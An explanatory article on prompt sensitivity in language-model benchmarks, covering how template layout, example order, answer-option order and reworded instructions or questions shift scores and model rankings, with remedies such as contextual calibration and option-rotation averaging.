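# Prompt sensitivity and paraphrase variance in language-model test results

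## What a test score measures and where phrasing enters

A language model is a program that continues a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software around it picks pieces one after another until the answer is complete. Developers and buyers judge these models largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A phrasing here means one concrete way of putting a request to a model, including both wording and format. Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's answers to change when the same request is phrased differently. It matters for testing because a benchmark normally uses only one phrasing of each question, while the people who later use the model will use many.

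### From a question to a score

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, uses a school science question as an example: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The dataset record contains the question, the four options and a key, which is iron. The question could have been worded differently, so the record already reflects a choice of phrasing, which testers who download the dataset usually inherit without noticing.

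The tester then inserts the record into a prompt template, the text and layout that stay the same for every question. Templates differ in small details. Gu and colleagues found that some published set-ups used "Question:" and others "Q:", that labels were written as "A." or "(A)", and that only some set-ups had a general instruction at the top. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) opened every prompt for MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, by announcing multiple-choice questions "(with answers)" about the subject being tested. Spacing is also part of the template. Most tokenizers, the components that cut text into the units (tokens) a model processes, treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens, so Gu and colleagues put a space in front of every label.

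The tester may place few-shot examples above the question, which are solved questions that show the model what kind of answer to give. Hendrycks and colleagues used a fixed set of five for each subject. Gu and colleagues also used five, picked by hand so that the correct answers would not be concentrated on one label. The tester must also choose the order of the examples, though few published results mention it.

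A test can present the answer options in more than one way. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares three formulations. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists all four options with letters, and the model has to produce a letter. In the cloze formulation, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester checks how probable each option ("basalt", "iron" and so on) is as a continuation. A hybrid formulation lists the options without letters, and the tester compares the probabilities of the full answer texts.

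All the choices so far concern the model's input. The last step is to turn its output into a score, and there are two common ways to do this.

One is log-likelihood scoring, which takes as the answer the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability, without letting it write freely. With lettered options this means comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". An option several tokens long gets the sum

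ℓ(a) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + …

where x is the prompt and a₁, a₂ and so on are the option's tokens in order. Every extra token lowers the sum, so long options start with a handicap. Testers correct for this by dividing by the number of characters, or they subtract the log-probability that the option would have without the question. These corrections can pick different winners, so the scoring method is itself a source of variation in results.

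The other method is to have the model write an answer. The rule for choosing each next token is called decoding. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens; at temperature 1, it follows the model's own probabilities. Sampled answers can differ between runs of the same prompt, so careful testers run each question several times.

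A person or program must then find the answer in the written text. The procedure in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first tries text patterns, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. It then passes the question and response to a small language model used only to return the letter, and falls back on the pattern match if that fails. The choice of extraction rule can change the score substantially. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, generated one set of answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems with the model Qwen3-8B and scored the same text under three plausible extraction rules. Accuracy was 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%.

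Each right answer then counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, and the score is the average over all questions.

The same model can get quite different scores on the same questions, depending on how the test is run. Gu and colleagues gathered published results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and found Llama-2-13B at 48.8% in one source and 67.6% in another. It trailed Llama-3-8B by less than a point on one public leaderboard but by 11 points in the Llama 3 documentation. The sources differed in several respects, including the number of examples and whether the answer options were lettered, so the differences between their results can't be attributed to any one of them. Verma concludes that an MMLU score needs to be reported with the exact model and tokenizer, the template, the examples and their order, the scoring method and the token position it reads, the software version,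 and the sample of questions.

### Kinds of change

Experiments on phrasing vary one or more of these choices and keep the task the same. The assumption that the task is unchanged is safer for some kinds of change than for others, and the table lists them roughly from safest to least safe.

| Kind of change | What it could do to the question about Earth's core |
|---|---|
| Layout | "Question:" becomes "Q:", or "A." becomes "(A)" |
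| Example order | The same five solved examples appear in another sequence |
| Option order | Iron moves from B to D |
| Typing errors | "Earth's croe is primarly composed of…" |
| Synonyms | "Primarily composed of" becomes "mainly made of" |
| Sentence structure | "Which of the following materials primarily composes Earth's core?" |
| Free paraphrase | "What would you mostly find in the core of our planet?" |

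Layout is the easiest part of a prompt to vary without changing its meaning. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) defined a small grammar of prompt formats in which each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the data. They varied separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style but never the descriptor's words, so reformatting a prompt could hardly change its meaning. Reordering answer options is nearly as safe, as long as the tester updates the answer key and no option refers to another by its letter.

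Rewording a prompt can go wrong in more ways than changing its layout or punctuation. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) distinguishes replacing words with synonyms from changing the grammar while keeping the vocabulary, for instance by turning an active sentence into a passive one. A free paraphrase does both and may also change the tone and length. In the strict sense, only rewording counts as paraphrase.

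Two studies that both test "typos" may not be making the same edit, as Tran (2026) notes in *perturber*, a software library that defines 68 prompt changes in 11 families and applies them one at a time. Studies also differ in how many edits they make. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite built on such changes, by default gives each word a 50% chance of containing a typo, which is much higher than most people's error rate.

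All these experiments assume that the altered prompt means the same as the original, which in practice means that it has the same correct response. Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, use a similar standard. In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether a new fact strengthens or weakens the claim that it is okay to cancel a job interview. The fact is that you are too lazy to get out of bed. The standard allows a version about lacking the motivation to leave a comfortable bed, but not one about feeling too sick to get up, because sickness is a decent reason to cancel and so changes the correct answer.

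People and programs sometimes get this judgement wrong. Romanou and colleagues had an LLM judge, a language model that assesses text in place of a person, check 2,400 questions after the four word-level changes most likely to do damage. It found five that had lost something essential, for example because the change had split the phrase "greater than". In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues checked machine-written paraphrases of instructions by hand and discarded 10% for one group of tasks and about 16% for another. Tran's judge had to decide whether the whole text kept its meaning, rather than whether the answer stayed the same, and it passed only 74% of word-level changes, though on just six source texts. So the error rate depends heavily on what one asks the judge. Errors also limit how small an effect an experiment can detect. If a tenth of the rewordings are faulty and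 nobody has removed them, a model may change its answers on a few per cent of questions without making a mistake.

### Measures on a small table

Suppose a tester puts four questions, or items, to a model in four phrasings each and writes 1 for a right answer.

| | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 | Phrasing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
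| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Each column gives the accuracy for one phrasing, and the mean is 62.5%. The spread is the highest score minus the lowest, which is 25 points here. Sclar and colleagues defined it for sets of prompt formats, but it applies to any set of phrasings. The worst-phrasing score is the lowest column score, 50%. Two testers could correctly report 75% and 50% for the same model if one used phrasing 1 and the other used phrasing 4.

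The rows, however, show that only item 3 depends on the phrasing. Items 1 and 2 are right in every phrasing, and item 4 is right in none. A flip is a change from right to wrong, or from an answer to a refusal, when only the phrasing changes, so one item in four flips. Half the items are right in every phrasing, and three quarters are right in at least one.

In this table the worst-phrasing score and the share of items right in every phrasing are both 50%, but only because the same item fails in both bad columns. If the four rows were 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 instead, every phrasing would score 75% and the spread would be zero, but no item would be right in every phrasing. Srikanth and colleagues make the same point with three imaginary models, all 80% accurate. One is right on every version of some problems and wrong on every version of the others, while another gets four out of five versions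 right on every problem.

In any such table, a column is meaningful only if its entries share something, as they do when phrasing 3 is a template that alters every item in the same way. When someone has paraphrased each question separately, the third paraphrase of one question has no particular relation to the third paraphrase of another, and the information is mostly in the rows. Rows can also vary by chance. If the model samples its answers, a row such as 1100 may come from luck rather than phrasing. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and therefore treat their figure for the effect of phrasing as an upper bound. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, collected 20 answers per question with the prompt unchanged, used them to estimate how much apparent change chance alone would produce, and subtracted that amount.

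Testers who compare several models also want to know whether rephrasing the prompt changes the models' ranking. A rank correlation measures how well two rankings of the same models agree, from 1 (identical) through about 0 (unrelated) to −1 (exactly reversed). Spearman's coefficient is based on the differences between each model's two ranks. Kendall's tau is based on the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders.

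A tester may therefore be asking whether the average score is stable when the phrasing changes, or whether the model will still handle a particular request correctly after someone rewords it. Someone choosing between models for general use may care mostly about the average. A user with one question gets one answer to one phrasing, so the model's success on other people's questions doesn't help them.

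In tests of real models, rewording questions has changed which ones a model gets right with little effect on its average accuracy. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, the newest of them from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across the phrasings. Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", in 1,172 science questions and saw almost no net change in any model's accuracy, although about fifty of each model's answers changed.

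Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models with a related change, putting a long run of nonsense words before the question without rewording it. GPT-5.5's average moved by less than one point on each of four benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, its average rose slightly, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by about 12 points after the correction for chance.

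## Experiments that change only the format or the order

Recent models often keep their average accuracy when the phrasing changes, even though individual answers flip. Models released between 2019 and 2023 were less steady. Some gained or lost tens of points on a whole test when a researcher removed a colon, swapped the order of two solved examples or moved the right answers to another letter, all without changing a word of the question.

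### Layout

Sclar and colleagues measured the effect of layout with FormatSpread, a tool that generates alternative formats for a task and searches them for the best and the worst. The tool uses their grammar of formats, which covers descriptors (such as "Passage"), separators, the characters between fields, and the labels in lists of options.

| Part of the format | Some of the possible values |
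|---|---|
| Casing of the descriptor | Passage, PASSAGE, passage |
| Separator after the descriptor | colon, double colon, dash, line break |
| Characters between fields | line break, comma, two vertical bars |
| Option labels | A, a, 1, I, i |
| Wrapping of the labels | (A), A., A), [A] |

Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. Further rules exclude unnatural combinations, such as a line break after a descriptor in a format that puts all its fields on one line. If the original format uses the same separator twice, both copies change together. If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, any mention of them in the instructions changes too.

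The experiment used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with instructions written by people. Nineteen were multiple-choice tasks and the rest asked the model to sort texts into categories. Sclar and colleagues kept the few-shot examples and their order the same for each task. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5, all models of 2022 and 2023. (The number before "B" in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.)

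Trying 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 model calls for a single task. FormatSpread saves most of them by treating the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of many slot machines by playing them. Each format is a machine, and a right answer is a win. The search uses a method called Thompson sampling:

1. For every format, the program keeps a Beta distribution, a curve showing which accuracies are plausible for that format. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α/(α + β). At the start β is 5 and α is 5x/(1 − x), where x is the accuracy of the original format, so every curve has its mean at x. (The program never lets α start below 1.1.)
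2. It draws one random accuracy from each curve and picks the format with the highest draw.
3. It tests that format on a small batch of questions that the format hasn't yet faced.
4. It adds the number of right answers to α and the number of wrong answers to β, then returns to step 2 until it has used half the budget.
5. It spends the other half looking for the worst format. It keeps all the counts so far but now picks the lowest draw each time.

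Suppose the original format scores 60%. Every format then starts with α = 7.5 and β = 5. If one of them gets 15 of its first 20 questions right, its α rises to 22.5 and its β to 10, so its mean rises to 69% and its curve narrows. A format with few tests has a wide curve and occasionally produces a high draw, so the program still tests it sometimes, whereas a format that has failed repeatedly almost never produces one.

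With 51,200 model calls for 320 formats, Thompson sampling found a best and a worst format whose true difference was within 1 point of the full spread. Dividing the calls equally among the formats came within 4 points, and another standard bandit method came within 11. Sclar and colleagues also took chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and found that accuracy rose or fell steadily along about a third of them, as would happen with a random ordering. Improving a good format one edit at a time would therefore not have worked well.

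With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across the models and numbers of examples. A fifth of the tasks had spreads of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions) did not remove the effect. In the search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, while LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6. These medians aren't directly comparable, because Sclar and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 on the text it wrote and LLaMA-2-70B by log-likelihood.

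Some very small edits had large effects. In a task on recognising types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% under log-likelihood scoring. When the model's written answer was scored instead, the same edit lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%, which suggests that the effect depends partly on the scoring method. Most single edits had much smaller effects, with 11% changing accuracy by 5 points or more under log-likelihood scoring.

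Testing ten formats gives only a lower bound on the spread between the best and worst scores in the full set of formats, because adding formats can widen the gap but can't narrow it. If one format in twenty scores very badly on a task, ten random formats will include none of the bad ones about 60% of the time. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. This bound applies to the questions in the test. On new questions, the same two formats would probably score a little closer together, since the best and worst results in any limited test are partly due to luck.

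Format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14.1% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so chance explains few of them. A tester can't avoid this by finding one format that works best for every model, because the better of two formats on LLaMA-2-7B was also better on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

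Because the model, questions and examples are the same in both runs, a difference in log-likelihood scores must come from the layout. But the comparison doesn't measure how often people use formats that score badly. FormatSpread searches for extremes, and its grammar combines separators and labels regardless of how common they are in real prompts. A tester who picks one format at random will usually see a smaller effect. Across 500 formats, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 4 points on the median task. Sclar and colleagues accept that a developer who has found one format that works well enough can test only that one, but they recommend reporting a range when comparing models or claiming that a model has a general ability.

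### The order of examples

Two groups had found an equally large effect from reordering few-shot examples in early 2021. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled sentences from film reviews and asked it to label further sentences as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four and tried all 24 orders of each. Changing the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. In one prompt with two examples, accuracy was 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive one first.

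Zhao and colleagues traced much of this to three biases. The model tended to answer with labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data. A label's position could matter more than its frequency. After three positive examples and then one negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new sentences negative. The bias toward common words appeared even when the examples were balanced. In a task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

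A bias of this kind can hide a model's ability to tell classes apart. For one prompt, GPT-3 gave most sentences a high probability of being positive, but still gave truly positive sentences higher probabilities than negative ones. Raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 68% brought accuracy to 94%.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the right cut-off without any labelled data. The tester keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the sentence to be judged with something empty of content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would call it positive with probability 50%. In their example GPT-3 gave 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for negative. The tester then divides each answer's probability for a real sentence by its probability for "N/A":

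corrected score of answer y = P(y | prompt, sentence) / P(y | prompt, "N/A")

and takes the answer with the highest corrected score. A sentence that the model rates 55% positive gets 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for negative, so the verdict changes to negative. In practice they averaged the probabilities over three empty inputs.

Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. When the largest GPT-3 model sorted news stories into four topics, given four examples, calibration raised its accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and reduced the standard deviation between sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. Calibration reduced the variation in most tasks, but in a few cases accuracy fell slightly.

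Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, applied the same calibration to the largest GPT-2 model. Accuracy was much higher but still varied widely between orders. Some orders probably make the model worse at telling the sentences apart, which no change of cut-off can fix.

Lu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. On film reviews, some orders of four examples gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Larger models varied less between orders on some tasks but not on others. With the largest GPT-3 model, the standard deviation of accuracy across orders was 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 points on separating subjective sentences from objective ones. Using more examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

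An order of examples that worked well for one model did not reliably work for another. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% on the next size down. When Lu and colleagues ranked all 24 orders on GPT-3 models of 2.7 and 175 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.05, so one model's ranking was almost no help in predicting the other's.

Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly everything the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to choose an order without labelled data. They had the model write new, unlabelled examples, classified these under each order, and preferred the orders whose predicted labels were most evenly spread. This raised accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms across 11 tasks. The method works best when the true labels are also balanced, because otherwise an even spread is the wrong target. *Order Matters* (2025) compared the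 effect of ordering examples with the effect of choosing them, and again found it difficult to identify orders that are good in general.

### The order and labels of answer options

Testers can also reorder the answer options in a multiple-choice test without changing their content. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks. In their simplest experiment, they moved the right answer to the same letter in every question, without telling the model. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, did the same with 11 models. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on MMLU, in per cent.

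| Model | Source | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | Zheng and colleagues | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Zheng and colleagues | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Zheng and colleagues | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Alzahrani and colleagues | 65.4 | 56.5 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
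| LLaMA-2-7B | Alzahrani and colleagues | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |

The columns show that the models tend to choose certain letters, a tendency Zheng and colleagues call selection bias. The high scores are therefore no better evidence of knowledge than the low ones, since a model that always answered A would score 100% in the "All at A" column. The bias differed between models, even within the same family. It also seems to depend on details of the test set-up, because the two rows for LLaMA-2-70B show a bias towards different letters on the same benchmark.

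A model that picks option A too often could be biased toward the letter or toward the first position. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two on GPT-3.5. They grouped questions by the letter of the right answer (A, B, C or D) and measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four groups. On MMLU this was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, left it almost unchanged at 5.1. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the answer cut it to 1.0. They concluded that the letters were the main cause and that position had a smaller, irregular effect. Telling the model that the options were in random order didn't reduce the bias, and neither did asking it to reason step by step.

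Alzahrani and colleagues questioned part of this evidence. When they shuffled options and letters in the 11 models they tested, the size of the bias changed so unevenly that they could not rule out position as a cause. They then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order. The bias remained and changed unpredictably when they shuffled either the symbols or the options, so they concluded that an option's position and its label both contribute to the bias.

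Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, PriDe, which doesn't need to separate the two causes. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to the product of a fixed preference for that letter and a real belief about the option beside it:

P(letter) ∝ preference(letter) × belief(option)

For a small share of the questions, say 5%, the tester rotates the options so that each one appears once beside each letter. Averaging the log-probabilities for each letter over these rotations cancels the effect of the options' content and leaves the model's bias toward each letter. The tester then divides each letter's probability on the remaining questions by that letter's bias. Like contextual calibration, this method doesn't require the right answers.

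Recent work suggests that a fixed preference for certain letters doesn't fully explain why reordering the options changes a model's answers. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested questions with 20 options, most of which the model gave almost no probability when it judged each option separately. Shuffling all the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling only the low-probability options still changed 15.3% and 6.0%, respectively. A preference for the remaining options' letters or positions can't explain these changes, because those letters and positions stayed the same.

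#### What happens to rankings

Selection bias can make one model look better than another. Llama-2-7B was last of the 11 models in Alzahrani and colleagues' original MMLU ranking, but with every right answer at A it came first. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.46, compared with 0.86 when the right answers were all at D. (The paper describes a rescaled version of tau, but its accuracy figures match these values on the ordinary scale from −1 to 1.)

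Shuffling the options is a more realistic test than putting every correct answer at A. Alzahrani and colleagues did this for three MMLU subjects, after rewriting answers such as "all of the above". Tau was 0.56, and Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth. But the three subjects have only about 300 questions, and most of the models scored between 30% and 40%, so a typical score has a standard error of nearly 3 points. That is larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models, so some of the reordering may be noise.

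Other edits had little effect on the ranking. Tau stayed above 0.9 on the whole benchmark when the instructions left out the subject, or when the prompt ended with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:". Replacing the few-shot examples with trivial ones also changed little. A ranking that is sensitive to one kind of format change may therefore not be equally sensitive to others.

#### Option order in newer models

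Small models still show the problem clearly. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024. The question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answers A in all four rotations of the options, so it is right only when heat is at A.

Averaging over rotations of the options improves accuracy, as one would expect if much of the error comes from the arrangement. In the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), which used tasks with 20 options, averaging raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 74.7% to 80.0% and cut its flip rate from 23.0% to 7.7%. Granite-3.3-8B's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 81.0%, and its flip rate fell from 35.3% to 14.3%. Before averaging, Qwen3-32B had a flip rate of 21.3%, close to that of Qwen3-8B, despite being four times the size. The drawback of averaging is that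 each rotation requires another model call.

Reordering the options affects stronger models much less on ordinary tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the five options in 1,037 questions from past American law school admission tests. None of the eight models showed a meaningful change in average accuracy. For the frontier models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, between 0.5% and 6.2% of results changed, compared with 25% to 30% for small models. Gains and losses were about equally common, which suggests random variation rather than a preference for certain positions.

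### Remedies compared, and later results on format

By 2025 there were several remedies, but researchers had mostly tested each one separately. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared them on eight open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used 52 tasks from the same collection as Sclar and colleagues, with ten formats for each. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two examples, and they compared four main methods against it:

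- **Batch calibration** works like contextual calibration but uses the test questions themselves instead of "N/A". It subtracts each answer's average log-probability over a batch of questions from its log-probability on the current one.
- **Template ensembles** average the answer probabilities over several formats.
- **Sensitivity-aware decoding** replaces random tokens in the prompt and penalises answers whose probability changes a lot.
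- **Fine-tuning with varied formats** trains the model on examples in many layouts. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added parameters.

Batch calibration did best, significantly reducing the spread on six of the eight models and raising average accuracy on all eight. Template ensembles reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, because one very bad format could lower the average. Fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy but reduced the spread on only one model, so training on many layouts had not made the models ignore layout.

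A weakness of batch calibration is that it subtracts each answer's average probability even when that average is high because the answer is usually correct. Seleznyov and colleagues built versions of the tasks in which the most common answer was correct for 90% of the questions. All the methods did worse on these versions, and batch calibration declined most. A tester who uses it needs some idea of how often each answer is correct.

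They also tested two larger models from early 2025 on ten of the tasks. With ordinary few-shot prompts, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On some single tasks, the larger models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points. Taking a majority vote over several formats, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, reduced their average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points without lowering accuracy. The larger models' smaller spreads fit the idea that larger models are more robust, but they were also trained differently from the small ones, so size may not be the reason.

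The evidence on training is now more mixed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that training on more templates per dataset narrowed the gap between the best and worst template, including for Qwen3-8B. The number of templates had a more reliable effect than the choice of templates. Good templates still didn't carry over well between models, and the best single template was the same across models for only about 30% of datasets.

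Two other studies from 2026 report large effects of "format" but change more than layout. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put the same questions into five wrappers, some of which asked for the answer in a particular form, such as the data format JSON. Averaged over seven tasks, the gap between the best and worst wrapper was 2.4 points for the 2024 model Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 for Phi-4, also from 2024. Most of Phi-4's loss came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. When asked for plain JSON, the model usually began with extra formatting marks, and Mehta cut off every reply at 24 tokens. Such failures matter to a developer whose software needs valid JSON, but they don't show that the model got the questions wrong.

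Asking for a particular output format can also make the answers worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that requests for JSON, XML, LaTeX or Markdown substantially reduced the reasoning and writing performance of six open-weight models. Most of the lost accuracy came from the request in the prompt, before any software forced the output into that format. Letting the models answer freely and convert their answers afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. Most recent closed models showed little or no loss.

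## Experiments that change the wording

A tester can reword either the instruction, which is the same for every question in a task, or the question itself. The first large study of rewording changed only the instructions. Most later studies have rewritten the questions, which is closer to what happens when different users ask for the same thing.

### Reworded instructions

In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues reported results for 20 models on 39 tasks, covering about 6.5 million test items. Sixteen were small open models such as Flan-T5, Alpaca and Vicuna. The other four came from OpenAI, the newest being GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ten tasks came from LMentry, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word that lacks a given letter. The rest came from BIG-bench, a larger and harder collection.

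Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write new instructions for 25 of their tasks. About 2,200 instructions passed a manual check for the LMentry tasks, and about 2,200 more passed for 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. For the other 14 tasks, they used 7 to 12 instructions each that people had written after the models were trained, so no model could have seen them before.

To find out whether different instructions put the models in the same order, they used Kendall's W, which measures agreement among any number of rankings. If m instructions each rank n models, and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, then

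W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

where R̄ is the average of the sums. Suppose two instructions rank three models 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2. The sums are 2, 5 and 5, their average is 4, and W is 12 × 6 / (4 × 24) = 0.75. Identical rankings give 1, and many unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

Kendall's W measures how consistently the models ranked across different instructions, with 1 meaning identical rankings. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMentry tasks, so a model's rank depended heavily on the instruction, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. Human-written instructions gave values from 0.32 to 0.91, which suggests that the disagreement wasn't limited to machine-written ones. The choice of instruction made a statistically significant difference to performance in 21 of the 25 tasks with machine-written instructions.

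Some pairs of instructions gave nearly opposite rankings. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp came first of 11 under one instruction and ninth under another. In 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of instructions produced rankings with a negative correlation. These are extreme cases, though. A task with 150 instructions has more than 11,000 pairs, and each instruction was tried on only 100 questions, so W is the better guide to what a tester would normally see.

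Changing a single word or punctuation mark could greatly change these models' accuracy. When "excludes" became "lacks" in the instruction to write a word without a certain letter, Flan-T5-XL's accuracy rose from 19% to 81%, while the smaller Flan-T5-large's fell from 54% to 12%. If the test used each of the 26 letters once, Flan-T5-XL went from 5 right answers to 21. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 picked the right rhyme 8% of the time when a comma introduced the two candidates and 85% when a colon did. Mizrahi and colleagues scored the BIG-bench tasks by exact string matching, so some of the variation on those tasks may come from right answers that were marked wrong because they took an unexpected form.

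The OpenAI models scored higher with the benchmarks' original instructions than their estimated average over the paraphrases in 72.5% of the combinations of model and task. For davinci, the oldest of the four models, the advantage averaged 21 points.

Mizrahi and colleagues therefore proposed different summary scores for different purposes. A developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product can compare models by their best instruction, preferably confirmed on fresh questions. Someone describing a model in general should report the average. A third score combines the two:

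combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

On an LMentry rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 0.74 with its best instruction and 0.17 on average across instructions, which gives a combined score of 0.32. Its best score tied for first, but a user who hadn't searched for that instruction would have found the model nearly useless for the task.

### The worst phrasing of each question

People who use a chatbot rarely write an instruction and a question as separate parts, so Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) reworded whole requests in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people then checked and corrected them. One request asks for a week's exercise routine with a rest day and at most 160 characters for each day. Two of its paraphrases, shown in the paper's conference slides, begin "Compose a weekly exercise schedule" and "Formulate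 a seven-day workout plan".

The study tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and six open models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral families on requests that have no single right answer. GPT-4 Turbo judged each response by estimating the probability that it was better than a reference response, which GPT-4 Turbo had also written.

Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29.2% over 11 versions of each request. The average was 9.4% when they counted only the lowest-scoring version of each request, and 54.9% when they counted only the highest-scoring version. No single style of phrasing would produce either figure, because the worst version of one request has no particular relation to the worst version of another. For answers that are either right or wrong, the equivalent of the lowest-scoring average is the share of questions that a model gets right in every phrasing.

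Like the spread, a worst-phrasing score depends on how many phrasings the tester tries. For Llama-2-70B-chat it was 21.0% with two versions, 14.0% with five and 9.4% with eleven, and adding the eleventh still lowered it by half a point. Worst-phrasing scores from studies with different numbers of paraphrases are therefore not comparable. Part of the gap between the worst and average scores may also come from chance in the responses and the judging, because the lowest of 11 noisy scores would fall below the average even if phrasing had no effect.

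If certain phrasings were bad for every model, testers could learn to avoid them. Cao and colleagues found almost none. The share of requests for which all the Llama models had the same worst version was 2%, and across all seven models it was close to zero. They also tried to predict the worst version from inside a model, and failed:

- Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, correlated with performance positively for some requests and negatively for about as many others.
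- A small network trained on the model's internal states to say which of two versions would do better was right about half the time.
- When asked to choose between the best and worst versions, Llama-2-70B-chat picked the best 59% of the time. The other models did little better than chance.

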